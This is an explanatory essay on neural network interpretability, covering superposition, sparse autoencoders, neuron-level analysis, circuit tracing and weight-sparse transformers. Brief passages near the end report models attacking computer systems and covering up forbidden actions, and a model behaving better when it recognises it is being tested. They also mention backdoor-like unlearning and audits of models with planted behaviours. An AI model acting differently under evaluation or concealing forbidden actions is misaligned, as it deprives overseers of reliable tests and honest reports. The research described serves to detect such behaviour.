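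The reply is convincing for uses that concern observable behaviour. It is weaker for failures too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs, because sampling would put their rate at zero and a partial explanation may not cover the part of the network responsible. Understanding five of the sixteen neurons is enough to edit the running maximum, but it doesn't rule out the other eleven sometimes doing something dangerous.

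## Large trained networks and how much of them can be read

Some language models have more than a trillion weights, over two billion times as many as the network that ARC could not fully explain. Researchers don't expect to understand such a model weight by weight, so they look for parts with a recognisable function and try to work out how those parts combine. For years many of them thought single neurons were the wrong parts to study, but in 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

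### How concepts can share neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. A well-known example in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

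Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates the idea with concepts that each switch on a pair of neurons. Three neurons make only three pairs, which saves nothing, but four neurons make six:

| Neurons | A and B | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | cat | chair | bread | rain | violin | Tuesday |

A cat sets A and B to 1 and leaves C and D at 0. A later neuron can test for any concept by adding up its pair and subtracting 1, with negative results becoming zero:

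reading = max(0, first + second − 1).

This gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other five. The network can therefore store six concepts without error if only one is present at a time. But neuron A responds to cats, chairs and bread, so it looks meaningless by itself.

Errors occur when concepts appear together. A cat on a Tuesday sets all four neurons to 1, so all six tests give 1, and a chair with a violin would have the same effect. But if each concept independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more of the six appear together in only about one input in 700. The savings also grow quickly with the number of neurons, since 100 neurons make 4,950 pairs. Text involves very many concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few of them, so a language model could gain a lot from this kind of packing.

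### Sparse autoencoders and their failures

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover overlapping features from a record of the first network's activity. It takes the pattern of activity x across a layer of neurons and rebuilds it as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (never below zero) and b is constant. Because there are usually more directions than neurons, many combinations could rebuild the same pattern. Training favours those with little activity by minimising

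|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

with λ setting the price of activity. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would learn six directions, one for each pair, and describe the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) as "cat" and nothing else.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded patterns, and found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. They left open whether the model is built from such features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a simple way to measure whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

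One problem is that the autoencoders miss a lot. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activity at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part may consist of a great many rare features, which would mean that the network has many special cases. It may instead be something that doesn't fit into directions at all, which would mean that directions are the wrong units.

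The method can also seem to succeed when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for chance. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders, and even methods that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

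Even in a random network, the word "Monday" produces its own pattern of activity, because the same input always passes through the same weights. An autoencoder can pick out that pattern as a feature, and anyone who sees the feature respond to "Monday" will call it interpretable. The label "Monday" is correct, but it describes the text, not anything the network has learned. Features in a trained network can reflect learned computations, but an average interpretability score doesn't show how many do, so researchers need a random network's score for comparison. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

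Even with a perfect set of features, the weights would be hard to read. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the features overlap there. In the four-neuron example, a later neuron that detects "cat" is also connected to "chair", because both use neuron A, even if that connection serves no purpose in the network.

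*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines an interference weight as a connection of this kind that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, so someone reading the weights could infer a role that the connection doesn't have. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between features went unused over millions of words and word fragments. To study such weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and scored each weight by how much it changed the output and whether the change helped.

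The network is densely coupled, but many of the connections do no useful work, unlike the unexpected connections in Thompson's chip, which affected its performance. If researchers could reliably identify the connections that do no useful work, they could delete those and study the much sparser network that was left.

### The return to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons, and this became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* now argues that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, so it wasn't storing a hidden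 car. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks that a neuron that responds to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape shared by cats' faces and cars.

Most neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements from later image classifiers, and reports that 99 to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because of superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons for lack of room, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures of concepts. This is good evidence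 that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network, though image classifiers may differ from language models.

In many recent language models, a neuron's activity is the product of two weighted sums:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where SiLU is a smooth version of the function that turns negative sums into zero. The second sum can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activity can be too. Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately because they may have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

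Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs were unrelated. Jacob described evolution similarly, with new uses growing out of old ones, and this example shows that a part produced by tinkering can still be understandable.

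The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as related, and acknowledges that the figure depends on how one counts weak activity. The figure is better evidence that unrelated concepts rarely share a neuron than that 90% of neurons have a precise meaning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons do instead of what makes them fire. An active neuron in a language model adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. The researchers asked which concepts that addition contributes, and checked their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

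One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards "John". It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of those inputs did not include the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

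Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts stored this way resemble a long list of special cases more than an arbitrary scramble.

These results rely on the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version of the lens. The lens also gives its results as words, so it may miss contributions that no word obviously describes.

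### Predicting what a neuron will do

A more demanding test is to predict a neuron's behaviour from a description of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. Cammarata was one of the researchers, so the study is not an independent check of the earlier essay, but it measures more than the essay did.

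Given only a description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its activity with values a model had predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Models also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion words and word fragments.

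The repair test is the best protection against the dead salmon problem. Descriptions of a random network's neurons might predict which words activate them, but disabling those neurons would do no comparable damage, because the network cannot do anything useful.

Tigges and colleagues also found that they could switch off most of a neuron layer's activity with little increase in the model's error. The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token (a word or word fragment) through only a few of its subnetworks. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activity in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's average error by 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activity.

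Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons directly to trace circuits. Together, these studies suggest that many earlier failures came from how researchers chose or described their units. Newer models may also have more readable neurons, as Cammarata's retrained image classifiers do.

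### Readable neurons in a model that nobody understands

*Media Monitor* reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer. ARC could describe some of the neurons in its 432-weight network but could not explain the network's accuracy. Potts's criticism is fair to the essay, which presents its claims as a working hypothesis, but less fair to the experiments that followed.

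The amount to explain also grows with the model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each one needed to keep the rise in its error to 2.9%. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Range of sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
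| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

An explanation of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model might have to account for 286,000 neurons. Even if each neuron has a clear label, nobody could hold such an explanation in mind. The count alone doesn't show whether the problem is many special cases, where each neuron makes a small, separate contribution, or dense coupling, where the neurons depend on one another.

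The result from Tigges and colleagues may look neat partly because of the model they chose. They also left one always-on expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the models sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether this also happens in the Goodfire model.

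Another objection concerns the texts used in the tests. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that a good explanation should predict what a model does in new situations, and suggests testing explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly. Testing on such inputs matters most for rare failures, because a neuron may do one thing in ordinary text and another when a backdoor trigger appears.

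Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model despite the neuron findings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that it occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and saving space matters much more in the stream. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata and Turner and colleagues have described different parts of the same model. The neurons could be readable while interference still makes the connections between them hard to read.

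### Tracing one calculation

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which produced the explanation of the Dallas prompt, is meant to show how parts combine. Researchers first train a replacement network whose features approximate what the model's neurons compute. They run it on a prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and discard the weak contributions. The remaining contributions form a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer. Researchers then test the graph by changing features in the original model.

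Lindsey and colleagues used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, say, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Small networks that learn modular addition also combine several partial results, but they get them from positions on circles.

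When a user asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. The model had not calculated the answer that way, but the wrong description need not be concealment. The model could have learned to explain addition from human-written text and learned to do addition separately.

Some of the same addition features were also active in quite different contexts. This counts against the idea that the model's arithmetic is completely fractured, with a separate mechanism for every setting.

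Such explanations are still the exception, since tracing gave insight on only about a quarter of the prompts. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew information from one word and not another. If the crucial computation on a prompt happens in attention, the graph will omit it however good the features are, which means the choice of units is wrong, or at least incomplete. Anything the replacement network fails to imitate appears in the graph as unexplained error.

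*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, also warns that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and says that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. They succeeded on many prompts, which suggests that the graphs were complicated rather than deliberately hidden. AI agents may now be able to do much of this work, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. Tracing neurons directly, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids the errors that a replacement network introduces.

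A trace explains what the model does on one prompt. To know what the model would do on every prompt, researchers would have to read the weights, which brings back the problem of interference.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can try to train more legible networks instead of explaining ordinary ones. One early attempt at Anthropic changed the function each neuron applies. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, this raised the share of neurons a person could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, without hurting performance. But it may have made some of the remaining features even harder to find.

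Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only a few neurons, or even just one, could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to mixtures of things.

They explain why with a toy model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four situations, A to D, are equally common, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average error is

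¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.8.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two words to choose between, and its error is

ln 2 ≈ 0.7.

Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two situations. A neuron can be polysemantic simply because a rough distinction that covers every case is more useful than a precise one that covers only a few.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead restricted the connections, training language models with most of the weights forced to zero. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with similar training error. Disabling a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model had no adequate substitute elsewhere.

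One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network learned a procedure close to one a programmer could write by hand. An early neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

The researchers estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one. They therefore also trained "bridges", which translate between the internal activity of a sparse model and that of an existing dense model, so that layers from the two can work together. They hope to study the readable sparse model and apply the findings to the dense one, but a successful translation doesn't prove that both models reach their answers in the same way.

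*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The zero weights need no explanation. In a dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each.

Dense connections are the clearest explanation for why these networks are hard to read, because restricting connections made circuits easier to separate. Clune and colleagues got a similar result when they penalized connections in simulated evolution. Ordinary models are therefore tangled partly because training doesn't limit how many connections they use. But the tasks were simple, and nobody knows how many connections a sparse model would need to match the best dense ones.

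### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers who once hoped for complete explanations disagree about whether to keep pursuing them. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It said it now tries to solve particular safety problems and uses experiments to check its progress.

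In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found internal activity connected with recognising a test, and when they weakened it, the model behaved somewhat worse. They learned that its good behaviour in tests partly depended on that recognition, without having a complete account of the model.

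Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to those decisions. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

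Readable parts are sometimes less useful for such work than other tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. In audits of models with planted behaviours, tools that only prompted the model often did better than tools that examined its internals.

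Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, here about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some appeared to work much like a backdoor. The methods train a model to forget a chosen set of texts, but a model can do badly on questions about a subject without having lost the knowledge. This is the clearest case of concealment among these results, though it was nothing like cryptographic protection, because the researchers could see how it worked partly by looking at ordinary neurons.

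Supporters of complete understanding reply that such tools are best at finding problems someone has already thought of. A detector for harmful text, for example, does not flag kinds of harm it was not built to recognise. Turner and colleagues still describe the ambition of reading a network like a computer program, and Cammarata thinks that large numbers of AI agents could now investigate networks neuron by neuron. ARC also still wants explanations good enough to estimate the risk of rare failures.

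The pragmatists have the stronger case for urgent work, because people already need to investigate models that misbehave, and researchers still can't fully explain even some tiny networks. The neuron findings make a full catalogue of a large model's parts more plausible than it seemed in 2023, but researchers know much less about how the parts interact.

A catalogue could still help auditors who do not know what they are looking for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviours that the extra training had added. This method needs a copy of the original model and cannot reveal problems the original already had.
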